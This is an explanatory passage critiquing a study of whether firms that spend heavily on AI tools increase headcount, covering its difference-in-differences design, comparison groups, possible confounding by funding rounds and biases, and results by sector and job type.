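Firms with engineers also adopt AI more often than firms without them. In the paper's chart, the adoption rate is 11.8% at firms with no engineers and 38.5% where engineers make up 30% to 50% of staff, but it falls to 32.9% where they are the majority. (The text again gives slightly different figures for the first two, 9% and 36%.) The authors guess that mixed workforces have enough technical skill to set up AI tools and enough other work to try them on.

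Adopters are also more likely to have venture capital backing: 34.0% do, compared with 9.5% of never-adopters. The paper doesn't split this figure by intensity, but the share is probably higher among high-intensity adopters, which are smaller, pay more and are more often in technology. Many of them could therefore resemble the firm in the earlier example, whose hires looked like an effect of AI because it spent new investment on both AI and staff.

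High-intensity adopters were also growing fastest before they adopted AI. Their median growth in the previous year was 8.9%, more than five times that of never-adopters, so the study doesn't use never-adopters as its main comparison group.

### Employers the sample leaves out

Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge that their sample isn't nationally representative and probably leans towards knowledge work and firms that adopt technology quickly. The sample includes only Ramp customers that put at least $60,000 a year through Ramp and have staff with online profiles. Many restaurants, farms and building firms would fail at least one of these conditions. Government employers are also largely absent. Public administration doesn't appear in the paper's chart of sectors, which omits any with fewer than 100 firms.

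The sample also excludes firms with fewer than five employees, which are very common but employ few people. According to the Richmond Fed article, workplaces with fewer than ten employees make up 73% of US workplaces but only about 10% of employment, while those with at least 1,000 make up 0.2% of workplaces and 29% of employment. The study includes some large firms, but hardly any of its high-intensity adopters can be large, because that group averages 27 employees. It therefore offers little evidence on what happens when a bank or a hospital chain starts to spend heavily on AI.

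The filters also remove startups that have used AI from the beginning, such as a company that paid for coding agents in its first month, because they have no record from before adoption. Some of these companies may be using AI to stay small, with five people doing work that would once have taken 20. Comparing headcount before and after adoption can't measure the jobs they would otherwise have created.

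## Comparing adopters with firms that adopted later

Kharazian and colleagues could compare adopters with firms that never adopted AI or with firms that adopted it later. They report results for both comparisons but rely on the one with later adopters.

### Why never-adopters are a poor comparison

After adoption, headcount was 0.063 log points (6.5%) higher at low-intensity adopters than at never-adopters, and 0.118 log points (about 12.5%) higher at high-intensity adopters. Both estimates are statistically significant, with standard errors of 0.011 and 0.015. But adopters were already growing faster than never-adopters before they paid for AI, so part of each gap would probably have appeared without it.

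By a rough calculation, if the median firm in each group had kept growing at its earlier rate for one more year, the high-intensity adopter would have gained about 7% relative to the never-adopter, and the low-intensity adopter about 4%, even if AI had no effect.

To look for such differences, the study takes each month from the twelfth to the second before adoption and compares how much the two groups grew between that month and the month just before adoption. If both had grown at the same rate, all 11 estimates would be close to zero. A month counts as a pre-period flag if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Against never-adopters, total headcount has flags in all 11 months for low-intensity adopters and in 8 of 11 for high-intensity adopters. A few narrower outcomes have fewer flags. For example, entry-level headcount at high-intensity adopters has none.

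The choice of comparison matters most for low-intensity adopters. Their headcount rose 6.5% relative to firms that never adopted AI, which might suggest that light AI use increases headcount, but it did not change significantly relative to firms that adopted later.

Firms that never adopt AI also become less typical as AI spreads. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a study of Danish firms, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) argue that by 2025 AI use was so common that the remaining non-users were no longer a credible comparison group.

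### How the preferred design works

The study's main estimates use a method that Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018) set out in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* for cases where firms adopt at different dates. The study applies it to high-intensity and low-intensity adopters separately, in these steps:

1. Put firms that adopted in the same month into a cohort, such as the March 2024 cohort.
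2. Pick a later month, such as September 2024, and find the not-yet adopters. These are the firms in the same intensity group that adopted in October 2024 or later.
3. Measure the average change in log headcount from February 2024, the month before the cohort adopted, to September 2024. Do this for the cohort and for the not-yet adopters.
4. Adjust for sector, so that a cohort with many software firms doesn't end up compared mainly with builders and retailers.
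5. Subtract the not-yet adopters' change from the cohort's change.
6. Repeat this for every cohort and month, then average the results, giving larger cohorts more weight.

The quantity in step 5 is an estimate of the group-time average treatment effect. Within one intensity group, its definition is:

ATT(g, t) = E[Yₜ(g) − Yₜ(0) | G = g]

Here G is a firm's adoption month, Yₜ(g) is its log headcount in month t if it adopts in month g, and Yₜ(0) is its log headcount in month t if it has still not adopted by then. E stands for the average, taken over the firms that adopted in month g. Nobody can observe Yₜ(0) for a firm that has already adopted, so the method fills it in under the parallel-trends assumption. Leaving out the sector adjustment, the estimate is:

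ATT(g, t) = (average change in log headcount from month g − 1 to month t in cohort g) − (average change over the same months at firms that adopt after month t)

Subtracting the adoption month g from the calendar month t gives the number of months since adoption, so the authors can average the estimates for all cohorts at month 12, for example. The headline figure of about 10% is the average of the estimates from the adoption month to month 24.

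Early adopters count for more in that average because they appear in the data for more months after adoption. Callaway and Sant'Anna note that those with the most to gain from a treatment may choose to take it first. If that happened with AI, firms adopting now should expect to gain less than the study's early adopters did.

The comparison group also shrinks over time. The last possible adoption month is December 2025, because the data end in February 2026 and must include a firm's first three months of AI spending. In November 2025, the only firms left in the comparison group are those that adopt in December. From December on there are none, so the last three months of headcount data can't contribute to the main estimates.

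### An example with three firms

Suppose three firms in the same sector and intensity group each start with 100 employees. Without AI, each would add two employees a quarter. AI adds three more in the quarter of adoption, a total of 12 by the next quarter, and a total of 26 by the quarter after that. The numbers are invented. To keep the sums simple, the example counts employees instead of using logarithms.

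| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, adopts in quarter 2 | 100 | 105 | 116 | 132 |
| Firm B, adopts in quarter 3 | 100 | 102 | 107 | 118 |
| Firm C, adopts in quarter 4 | 100 | 102 | 104 | 109 |

The method produces three estimates:

- **Firm A in quarter 2:** A has gained five employees since quarter 1. B and C, neither of which has adopted, have each gained two. The estimated effect is 5 − 2 = 3.
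- **Firm A in quarter 3:** A has gained 16 since quarter 1. B has now adopted and drops out of the comparison, which leaves C with a gain of four. The effect is 16 − 4 = 12.
- **Firm B in quarter 3:** B has gained five since quarter 2, and C has gained two. The effect is 5 − 2 = 3.

All three are correct, and their average is six. The method gives no estimate for quarter 4, because every firm has adopted by then. It therefore leaves out A's gain of 26 and any effect on C. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) works through a case with the same structure, in which three regions all eventually receive a treatment and the comparison group shrinks from two regions to one.

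Until a few years ago, most economists would have run a single regression on all 12 numbers:

headcount = firm effect + quarter effect + β × (1 if the firm has adopted, otherwise 0) + error

This is a two-way fixed effects regression. The firm effects account for lasting differences between firms, and the quarter effects account for anything that affects every firm at once, so β should measure the effect of AI. For the three firms above, β is −3, which would mean that AI reduced headcount by three at each adopter, even though AI raised headcount at every firm in every quarter after adoption.

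The error arises because the regression also uses firms that have already adopted as a comparison for firms that adopt later. Between quarters 3 and 4, C adopts AI and gains five employees. Over the same period A gains 16, mostly because its own AI gains are still building up. Next to A, C seems to have lost 11 employees by adopting. In effect, β is a weighted average of the six true gains, and A's gain in quarter 4 has a negative weight:

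0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 12 − 0.3 × 26 + 0.4 × 3 + 0 × 12 + 0.3 × 3 = −3

The first three terms are for A, the next two for B and the last for C. A larger gain for A in quarter 4 lowers the estimated effect of AI on employment.

In *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025) warn that such regressions can produce estimates of the wrong size or even the wrong sign. The problem is often milder than in this example. For *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) used AI agents to rerun 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers. Switching to a method like Callaway and Sant'Anna's reversed the sign in 14.9% of comparisons, but only 3.9% of comparisons had both a reversed sign and a significant difference between the two estimates. The newer method was also less precise, with standard errors 40% larger on average.

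The Ramp and Revelio study was still right to avoid the older regression, because its estimates for high-intensity adopters keep growing for two years after adoption, and effects that build up like this cause the problem in the three-firm example. But the newer method only ensures that the study compares adopters with firms that haven't adopted yet, not that the two groups would have grown alike without adoption.

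### Testing the parallel-trends assumption

Callaway and Sant'Anna call the parallel trends assumption "fundamentally untestable" because it concerns what adopters would have done if they hadn't adopted. Researchers can only check whether the groups moved together before adoption and assume that they would have continued to.

For low-intensity adopters, total headcount has no pre-period flags when the comparison is with not-yet adopters, down from 11 against never-adopters. High-intensity adopters still have 3 flags out of 11, which Kharazian and colleagues describe as "less clean". In this group, the number of flags ranges from none for sales staff to 5 for staff with MBAs.

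Three flags are more than chance would usually produce. If the groups had grown alike, each month would have a 5% chance of a false flag, which averages to about half a flag over 11 months. Three or more would occur only about 1.5% of the time if the months were independent, but they aren't. Headcount changes slowly, and the study compares every month with the same base month, so one unusual figure in that month could trigger several flags. Callaway and Sant'Anna recommend wider confidence bands that account for testing many months together, while the study's flags use ordinary intervals for each month. Some of the three flags might disappear with the wider bands.

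The fall from eight flags to three may overstate how much better the second comparison is. There are far fewer high-intensity not-yet adopters than never-adopters, so the estimates are less precise and small differences are harder to detect.

The authors' main reply is a chart that indexes headcount to 100 in the month before adoption. In the year before adoption, the lines for adopters and not-yet adopters "track closely", while the line for never-adopters is visibly flatter. This is good evidence that later adopters are a better comparison group than never-adopters. But the chart pools all adopters, 70% of which are low-intensity, so it mostly supports the finding of no significant change in the low-intensity group. It is weaker support for the 10% figure, which comes from the group with the flags.

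A steady difference in growth is unlikely to explain the whole 10%. To produce an average gap of 0.097 log points over the two years, high-intensity adopters would have had to outgrow their comparison firms by at least 9% a year for reasons unrelated to AI. Their median growth before adoption was only 8.9% in total, and the comparison firms were growing too. But a smaller lasting gap of, say, 3% a year would explain up to a third of the result.

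The design also assumes that firms don't change their hiring in anticipation of AI. Suppose a company expects an AI system to take over some of its work and freezes hiring for three months before buying it. Its headcount in the base month would be unusually low, and if it then resumed normal hiring, the catch-up would look like an effect of AI. Some of this might show up as pre-period flags, but a freeze of a month or two could easily go undetected.

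### Firms that buy AI and hire for the same reason

A more serious problem is that a funding round can pay for both AI and new staff. For example, two startups could each have 20 employees. The first raises money in March 2024, starts paying for AI in April, and has 25 employees by December. The second raises money in March 2025 and adopts AI that April. Both had a steady headcount until the first one raised money, so their earlier trends would not reveal a problem. In December 2024, the study would compare 25 employees with 20 and attribute the 25% difference to AI, even if the new investment paid for every hire.

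Comparing adopters with firms that adopted later doesn't rule out new funding as the cause of the rise in headcount. The later adopters may be the same kind of firm, with the same kind of investors, but they raise money at a different time. The gradual pace of the rise after adoption doesn't rule out funding either, because a company that has just raised money also takes months to recruit.

This probably affects the sample. Adopters are more than three times as likely as never-adopters to have venture capital backing, and Big Technology points out that such companies have "an imperative to grow". UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* describes how young companies typically add staff as they raise capital. It reports research by Gupta, Qian and colleagues, who find that generative AI is weakening this link, so a funding round may now lead to fewer hires than before.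 But the problem would remain unless the link had become very weak.

Kharazian writes in Ramp's own launch letter that who funded a company predicts AI adoption better than its sector does, which strengthens the concern. The preferred estimates adjust for sector but not for funding. The paper explains that adding firm-level controls, including earlier growth, did little to improve the pre-period checks. That is a weak reason to leave funding out, because a funding round that coincides with adoption wouldn't show up in those checks. The paper doesn't report how these controls changed the estimates after adoption.

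In HCAMag's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else*, Kharazian responds to the objection that adopters were growing anyway by saying that growth "accelerates following AI adoption" even among firms that had been growing at similar rates. Herrera (2026), in *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up*, reports a similar answer to the objection that the heaviest adopters were small firms that might have grown regardless. This answer deals reasonably well with firms that were always going to grow faster, but not with funding rounds, which would also make growth accelerate at about the time of adoption.

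The authors could test this by comparing adopters with firms that raised money in the same quarter but had not yet adopted AI. Ramp could also check whether spending on things unrelated to AI, such as office furniture or advertising, jumps in the month a firm adopts. A jump would suggest that the firm had new money to spend and that AI was only one of the things it bought.

Other studies of AI adoption face the same difficulty. The payroll company Gusto compared small businesses that had adopted AI with others that knew about it but hadn't. In a report quoted in Axios' *Small businesses that adopt AI hire more workers* (2026), Gusto cautions that early adopters "may differ in ways we can't observe". Bonin and colleagues used each Danish firm's employment in 2021 and 2022 to project its path, then compared how far adopters and non-adopters departed from their own projections. This removes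 steady differences in growth, which would help with the flagged pre-period estimates for high-intensity adopters, but it doesn't remove the effect of a sudden event such as a funding round. Bonin and colleagues say that a firm's AI use and employment probably both follow from a wider strategy, and they don't claim to have found a causal effect.

### Possible bias from the grouping rule

The way the study groups adopters by intensity could also inflate the result for high-intensity adopters. This is an inference from the study's formulas. The paper doesn't discuss it, and nobody seems to have tested it.

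The study calculates AI spending per employee using headcount from the month before a firm adopts AI. For early adopters, that month comes before the period over which the study measures their growth. But a firm that adopts later has served as a comparison for months by the time its headcount is measured. If it grew during those months, the same AI bill amounts to less spending per employee, and the firm is more likely to be placed in the low-intensity group. This removes some of the fastest-growing firms from the high-intensity comparison group.

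Suppose firms E and F both have 16 employees in December 2023. Both adopt AI in January 2025 and spend $400 a month on it for the first three months. Assume the cut-off between the groups is $20 per employee per month.

| | Headcount, December 2023 | Headcount, December 2024 | AI spending per employee | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm E | 16 | 16 | $400 ÷ 16 = $25 | High-intensity |
| Firm F | 16 | 25 | $400 ÷ 25 = $16 | Low-intensity |

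Firm D also has 16 employees in December 2023, but it adopts in January 2024 as a high-intensity firm and has 20 employees by the end of the year. Its 25% growth equals the average growth of E and F in log terms, so a comparison with both would show no effect of AI. But the study would compare D only with E, which didn't grow, and estimate an effect of 25%. F would instead raise the growth of the low-intensity comparison group and make low-intensity adopters look worse. Shrinking makes a firm more likely to count as high-intensity, so shrinking firms pull down the growth of the high-intensity comparison group.

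Pre-period flags might not reveal the bias. Before the early firms adopt, the rule selects for slow growers among both the adopters and the comparison firms, because a small headcount makes a firm in either group look more intensive. Afterwards, it selects for slow growers only among the comparison firms. A gap between the groups could therefore open at adoption and widen over time, much as it would if AI had a real effect.

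Two things limit the problem. The first is that AI spending often rises with headcount, especially when a firm buys a subscription for each employee. If F had increased its planned spending in step with its staff, it would have spent $625 a month, or $25 per employee, and would have stayed in the high-intensity group. More generally, if AI spending is proportional to headcount raised to the power a, spending per employee is proportional to headcount raised to the power a − 1. The bias is largest when a is zero, as in the table, and disappears when a is one. When a is above one, growing firms increase their AI spending faster than their headcount, and the bias makes the high-intensity estimate too low.

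The other limit is that high-intensity adopters grew faster before adoption than low-intensity adopters. If the grouping rule were the main influence on which group a firm falls into, high-intensity adopters should have grown more slowly. Other differences, such as the larger share of technology firms among high-intensity adopters, evidently matter more. The rule could still cause a bias, because the difference might have been even larger without it.

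One pattern in the published estimates fits the bias. Switching the comparison from never-adopters to not-yet adopters lowers the low-intensity estimate by 0.069 log points, but the high-intensity estimate by only 0.021. This implies, roughly, that low-intensity not-yet adopters outgrew never-adopters by much more than high-intensity ones did. One would expect this if the rule had moved growing firms from one comparison group to the other, but it is otherwise surprising, because high-intensity firms grew faster before adoption. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two sets of estimates cover somewhat different firms and months, and the standard errors are large enough for chance to explain the discrepancy.

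The size of the bias is unknown, but the authors could measure it with data they already have. For each cohort, they could regroup the not-yet adopters using headcount from the month before that cohort adopted. In the example, they would use December 2023 headcount for all three firms, which would put both E and F in the high-intensity group at $25. Econometricians often use earlier values in this way. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (Caetano, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a value from before treatment can stand in for a later one that the treatment may have changed. The problem here is a little different, because F's growth distorts the grouping even though AI didn't cause that growth.

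This check could err in the opposite direction. If F's AI spending had risen with its staff to $625, dividing by its old headcount of 16 would give $39 per employee. Growing firms would then be more likely to count as high-intensity. As long as AI spending rises with headcount but no faster, the original rule would tend to overstate the effect and the alternative to understate it. If both gave an answer near 10%, the grouping rule would matter little.

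## How much headcount grew, when, and at what level of spending

Kharazian and colleagues report these average gaps in headcount between adopters and not-yet adopters, from the adoption month to month 24:

| | High-intensity adopters | Low-intensity adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate, log points | 0.097 | −0.006 |
| Standard error | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| 95% interval, log points | 0.054 to 0.140 | −0.037 to 0.025 |
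| Estimate, percent | +10.2% | −0.6% |
| 95% interval, percent | +5.5% to +15.0% | −3.7% to +2.6% |

The difference between the two groups, 0.103 log points, is unlikely to be due to chance. It is nearly four times its standard error, which is about √(0.022² + 0.016²) = 0.027 because no firm belongs to both groups. The high-intensity estimate is still the less reliable of the two, because of its pre-period flags and the possible bias from the grouping rule.

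### How the gap grew month by month

In the month they adopted AI, high-intensity adopters had almost the same headcount as they would have had if they had grown like the comparison firms. The gap then widened for two years:

| Months after adoption | Gap, log points | Gap, percent | Latest adoption month included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.3% | November 2025 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 2.0% | August 2025 |
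| 6 | 0.071 | 7.4% | May 2025 |
| 12 | 0.188 | 20.7% | November 2024 |
| 18 | 0.277 | 31.9% | May 2024 |
| 24 | 0.452 | 57.1% | November 2023 |

The last column follows from the study's design, which leaves no comparison firms after November 2025. If the comparison firms had stayed the same size, an adopter that started with 27 employees would have had about 29 after six months, 33 after a year and 42 after two years.

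The 57% is much less certain than the 10%. The authors warn that confidence intervals widen late in the period because fewer firms have been adopters for that long. The month-24 estimate includes only firms that adopted by November 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release. For firms that adopted that November, the only comparison firms left at month 24 are those that adopted in December 2025. The estimate therefore compares some of the earliest adopters with some of the latest, which may be quite different businesses.

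Between months 3 and 18, the headcount gap grew by about 0.017 log points a month, which means high-intensity adopters outgrew the comparison firms by roughly 1.7% a month. This rate was nearly constant, as the estimates for months 6 and 12 lie close to a straight line between those for months 3 and 18.

Kharazian writes in the launch letter that firms don't increase headcount until 6 to 12 months after adoption. The estimates suggest a somewhat earlier start, since the gap was already 7.4% at month 6 and most of it had opened since month 3. The gap may have taken longer to become statistically significant, but the paper's text gives no standard errors for individual months.

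### What the 10% measures

The 10% is the average gap over all the months after adoption, including the early months, when there was hardly any gap. The study estimates that the gap was 57% after two years.

The 10% average looks low compared with the monthly figures. If the gap changed linearly between the six published points, an unweighted average over all 25 months would be about 0.19 log points, or 21%. The study's average is about half that because it gives more weight to months with data from more firms. Nearly every adopter contributes to the estimate for month 0, but only the earliest adopters contribute to month 24, so the early months, when the gap is small, count more.

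*Getting Started with the did Package*, a tutorial for software that implements Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, has a simple example. Three groups of equal size start a treatment one period apart. The effect is 1 in a group's first period of treatment, 2 in its second and 3 in its third. The data end after the first group has had three periods of treatment, the next group two and the last group one. There are at least two ways to average the effects:

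- **Giving each group equal weight in each period:** (1 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 1.67
- **Giving each length of treatment equal weight:** (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 3 = 2

The tutorial's simulated data produce 1.66 and 1.99. The Ramp and Revelio study uses the first kind of average.

The paper doesn't report how many firms contribute to each month's estimate. If the number fell by one each month, from 25 firms at month 0 to one at month 24, the weighted average would be about 0.116 log points. The published average is 0.097, so the early months must have more weight than in this example. The gap passed 0.097 a little over seven months after adoption, so the headline result is about the gap expected at a firm seven months after it adopted AI.

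For most purposes, the tutorial recommends instead averaging the effects within each group and then across groups, so that a group doesn't count for more just because the data cover it for longer. In the example this gives 1.49, the lowest of the three. This method would probably also lower the Ramp and Revelio figure, because recent adopters, whose gaps have had little time to grow, would count as much as early ones.

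In the study, headcount at firms investing heavily in AI averaged 10% above that of comparable firms during the two years after adoption. Kharazian's letter says that these firms "grow headcount 10% over the two years following adoption", and the paper uses similar language. Most readers would wrongly take that to mean total growth of 10% after two years, or about 5% a year.

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, repeats the two-year wording. The second time it mentions the result, it attributes the 10% to "firms adopting AI" in general, but 70% of adopters were low-intensity. Weighting the estimates for high- and low-intensity adopters by the number of firms in each group gives about 2.5% for all adopters.

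### Why the gap might have taken time to appear

Kharazian and colleagues suggest that headcount rose gradually because firms have to find uses for AI, work out good practices and fit the tools into their work before they gain enough to expand. Kharazian also told HCAMag that workforce changes take time to work through an organisation.

A delay like this has precedents. SIEPR notes that a firm's measured productivity can fall at first when it adopts a new technology, because it has to divert resources to reorganise. Companies invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but measurable economic returns didn't appear until the late 1990s. But that delay was far longer than six months, and the study has no direct measure of learning, such as how many employees use AI or what they use it for.

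Ordinary recruitment would also produce a slow start, whether the reason for expanding was AI, a large new customer or money from investors.

The headcount gap between high-intensity adopters and the comparison firms widened by only about 0.006 log points a month in the first three months after adoption, then about three times as fast. If high-intensity adopters had always had the same growth advantage, the gap should have widened at the faster rate from the adoption month. A constant advantage is therefore a poor explanation on its own. A change in the firm's circumstances around the time of adoption, such as a funding round, fits the pattern better.

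Kharazian says that high-intensity adopters spent more on AI per employee after the first three months, so part of the later headcount growth could come from using more AI. The tools also improved. A firm that adopted AI in early 2023 probably started with a chatbot, but by month 24 it could buy coding agents, which were much more capable.

Comparing firms that adopted in 2023 with firms that adopted in 2025, each at month 6, could help show why the gap took time to open. It should have opened faster for the 2025 adopters if better tools were responsible, and after about the same delay for both groups if each firm had to learn for itself. The paper doesn't report separate results by adoption date.

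A rising average can also come from a change in which firms it includes. Callaway and Sant'Anna illustrate this with three groups in which the effect shrinks over time in every group, yet the average across groups rises. The same thing happens with these invented figures for headcount, in which each year has the same number of adopters:

| Adoption year | Gap at month 6 | Gap at month 12 | Gap at month 24 |
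|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30% | 28% | 25% |
| 2024 | 12% | 10% | No data yet |
| 2025 | 0% | No data yet | No data yet |
| Average of available data | 14% | 19% | 25% |

The average rises from 14% to 25% because the less successful groups drop out of it. Callaway and Sant'Anna address this by following the same groups throughout. In the table, only the 2023 row does this, and there the figure falls from 30% to 25%. However, a longer follow-up leaves fewer groups to study.

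This can't explain the whole rise in the Ramp and Revelio study. The study measures every gap from the month before adoption, and headcount rarely jumps within a month, so the gap for the earliest adopters must have started near zero. By month 24, it had grown to 57% for those firms.

The changing mix of adopters matters more for what other firms should expect. Firms that adopted in 2025 contribute only to the first part of the path, so their gap could level off at 10% and still be consistent with all the published estimates. A path for a fixed set of adopters would help, but the paper doesn't include one.

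### A spending threshold or different kinds of firm

The authors also conclude that AI spending has to pass a threshold before a firm grows. They write that enterprise chat subscriptions "do not appear to be enough", and neither do a few months of experimental spending. Kharazian told HCAMag that many firms' use of AI is "pretty minimal", with a few chatbot subscriptions that employees haven't built into their work. Such limited use would plausibly have little effect on hiring.

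The averages for low- and high-intensity adopters can't show that a spending threshold exists. Suppose there is no threshold, and headcount rises by 0.3% for each dollar of monthly AI spending per employee. Headcount would then be about 0.8% higher at low-intensity adopters, which spent an average of $2.78, and about 10% higher at high-intensity adopters, which spent an average of $33.67. Both results are well within the study's confidence intervals.

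Dividing adopters into ten groups by spending instead of two could reveal a threshold, which would appear as several groups with no headcount growth followed by a sharp rise. Even separate results for the bottom and middle thirds, which the study combines into its low-intensity group, would be informative.

The study's claims about chat subscriptions and experimental spending go further than its results. It doesn't report headcount separately for firms that bought only chat subscriptions and firms that also bought coding agents, or for firms that stopped paying and firms that continued.

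The two groups also differ in much more than their use of AI. A typical AI bill can be approximated by multiplying each group's average headcount by its average spending per employee:

| | High-intensity adopters | Low-intensity adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Average headcount | 26.7 | 193.4 |
| Average monthly AI spending per employee | $33.67 | $2.78 |
| Approximate monthly AI bill | $900 | $540 |

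High-intensity adopters spent about 12 times as much per employee, mostly because they had about one-seventh as many employees. By this rough calculation, their total bills were less than twice as large. The groups also differed in earlier growth, pay and sector.

Because the study compares each group with firms that adopted AI later at the same intensity, these differences don't necessarily bias either estimate, but they make it hard to tell why the estimates differ. Small firms might gain more from AI at any level of spending, or small firms that buy a lot of AI might be unusually ambitious. In either case, a company with 200 employees that raised its spending from $3 to $30 per employee might see no change in headcount. The paper doesn't report results by firm size, which would be the first thing to check.

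The amounts involved also give some reason to doubt that AI spending caused the growth in headcount. An AI bill of $900 a month is about $10,800 a year. For a firm with 26.7 employees, a 10.2% higher headcount means 2.7 more people, who would cost about $340,000 a year at the group's average salary. Such a small AI bill could easily be a sign that a firm was about to expand rather than the cause of the expansion, although a tool can be worth far more than its price, and these firms' AI spending did rise later.

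Gusto's *Small Businesses that Adopted AI Are Hiring Faster* (2026), a study of smaller businesses, found no sign of a threshold. The payroll company linked an April 2025 survey with the payroll records of 1,593 businesses that used AI and 669 that knew about it but didn't use it, and also used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. Headcount at the AI users was about 7% higher by the end of the first year, and businesses that used AI for everyday tasks gained as much as those that had built it deeply into their operations.

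In Gusto's results, businesses with fewer than ten employees had about 10% higher headcount than comparable businesses, while those with 10 to 24 showed no measurable change. This supports the idea that small firms respond differently, but it doesn't neatly explain the Ramp and Revelio result, because high-intensity adopters in that study averaged 27 employees.

Gusto's findings don't rule out a threshold, because the two studies differ too much. Gusto asked businesses how deeply they used AI rather than measuring their spending. Its comparison group also included businesses that never adopted AI, and even the low-intensity adopters in the Ramp and Revelio study seemed to grow when compared with such firms. But Gusto says its result holds with a different comparison group, so the choice of group may not explain the disagreement.

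Gusto's estimates also show less of a delay, rising from about 4.5% to 6.8% over the year. But the businesses reported only the year they first used AI, so the data can't show whether hiring began after one month or six.

### The unknown mechanism

Kharazian and colleagues write that they don't know which practices produced the growth. Their candidates include faster product development, more productive salespeople, automated customer support and new lines of business. They add that firms that have learned how to grow with AI have no incentive to share their methods.

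This concession still rests on the assumption that AI produced the growth. The explanations listed are all ways AI could help a firm expand, and they leave out the possibility that something else led the firm both to hire and to buy AI.

Sales data would help separate these explanations. If firms expanded because AI made them more productive, output or sales should usually rise before headcount or along with it. If a funding round paid for both the AI and the new staff, headcount could rise well before sales. The study measures AI spending and employment but not revenue, so it can't be used to distinguish the two patterns.

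## Which sectors and jobs grew, and how many jobs that represents

The study's results by sector and type of job give some clues about what drove the growth. Kharazian and colleagues repeated their main comparison within six groups of sectors, so that a high-intensity adopter in finance, for example, was compared only with high-intensity not-yet adopters in finance:

| Sector group | Estimate, log points | Standard error | Percent | 95% interval, percent | Pre-period flags |
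|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.126 | 0.058 | +13.4% | +1% to +27% | 0 of 11 |
| Professional and technical services | 0.069 | 0.049 | +7.1% | −3% to +18% | 3 of 11 |
| Health, education and public services | 0.052 | 0.144 | +5.3% | −21% to +40% | 3 of 11 |
| Industry, trade, logistics and resources | −0.005 | 0.044 | −0.5% | −9% to +8% | 0 of 11 |
| Consumer, administrative, real estate and other services | −0.012 | 0.041 | −1.2% | −9% to +7% | 0 of 11 |
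| Finance and insurance | −0.030 | 0.080 | −3.0% | −17% to +13% | 0 of 11 |

Only the estimate for Information is statistically significant. Among low-intensity adopters, no sector group had a significant change.

### What the non-significant sector results mean

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no effect, but it does not show that there was none. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, warns that researchers often confuse the two and recommends confidence intervals as one way to tell them apart.

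In the table, the interval for health, education and public services includes both a fall in headcount of a fifth and a rise of two-fifths, so the study offers almost no information about AI's effect there. The intervals for industry and for consumer services are much narrower, and both exclude a gain of 10%. This is reasonable evidence that heavy AI spending did less to raise headcount in those sectors than the headline figure suggests. But none of the five non-significant results rules out a change of 5% in either direction, whereas the result for all low-intensity adopters does.

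Small samples often miss real effects (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019, *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*). If AI had raised headcount in finance by 10.2%, an estimate with a standard error of 0.080 would be statistically significant only about 23% of the time.

Two groups don't necessarily differ just because one result is statistically significant and the other isn't. The estimates for Information and professional services differ by 0.057 log points, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.076, so chance could easily explain it. HCAMag reported that almost all the headcount gains were at technology firms, but these estimates can't establish that.

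Comparing Information with the other five sectors combined gives stronger evidence of a difference. The precision-weighted average of those five estimates is about 0.010. The Information estimate is 0.116 higher, or about 1.85 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The Information result could also be a fluke, because six independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 26% of the time even if AI had no effect in any sector. The authors say the result matched their expectations, which makes a fluke less likely, and I think Information firms probably did grow more.

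The sector estimates also seem too low to add up to the headline figure. The paper doesn't report how many high-intensity adopters are in each sector, but 63.8% are in information, finance or professional services. If all of these were in information, and the rest matched the unweighted average of the three remaining estimates, about 0.012, the overall average would be 0.638 × 0.126 + 0.362 × 0.012 ≈ 0.085, below the published 0.097. A realistic mix would give an even lower figure.

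The discrepancy may be only an effect of splitting the sample, which leaves some adopters without comparison firms in the later months, when the gap is largest, and so would lower the sector averages. The main estimate may also fail to adjust fully for differences between sectors, in which case the 10% is somewhat too high. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

### Growth by type of job

Headcount at high-intensity adopters rose across most types of job:

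| Type of job | Estimate | Standard error | Percent, as reported | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.098 | 0.027 | +10.3% | Yes |
| Administration | 0.075 | 0.021 | +7.8% | Yes |
| Engineering | 0.070 | 0.031 | +7.3% | Yes |
| Customer service | 0.061 | 0.025 | +6.3% | Yes |
| Marketing | 0.055 | 0.029 | +5.7% | No, only at 10% |
| Science | 0.054 | 0.017 | +5.6% | Yes |
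| Finance | 0.045 | 0.024 | +4.6% | No, only at 10% |
| Operations | 0.022 | 0.021 | +2.2% | No |

The marketing estimate also has three pre-period flags, so it is less reliable than the finance estimate, though larger. The authors write that operations is the only category in which high-intensity firms "did not grow headcount". The interval there runs from about −2% to +6%, so the study did not detect growth but cannot rule it out.

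The percentages in this table are less reliable than the one for total headcount. A small firm may have no scientists or marketers, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the authors added one to the count for each type of job before taking the logarithm. *Logs with zeros?* (Chen and Roth, 2022) shows that one shouldn't read such estimates as percentages when some firms move from zero to a positive number.

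For example, a firm that hires its first scientist contributes log(2) − log(1) = 0.693, although an increase from zero to one can't be expressed as a percentage. If AI led 8% of firms to hire a first scientist and changed nothing else, the estimate would be about 0.055, almost exactly the published figure.

Adding one also makes growth in small teams look slower. If a team grows from two to three, the true increase is 50%, but the formula gives log(4/3) = 0.288, or 33%. For a team that grows from 20 to 30, it gives 48%. This may be why total headcount rose by 10.2% although only one of the eight job categories rose that much. The effect also means the order of the table partly reflects how many people firms employ in each type of job.

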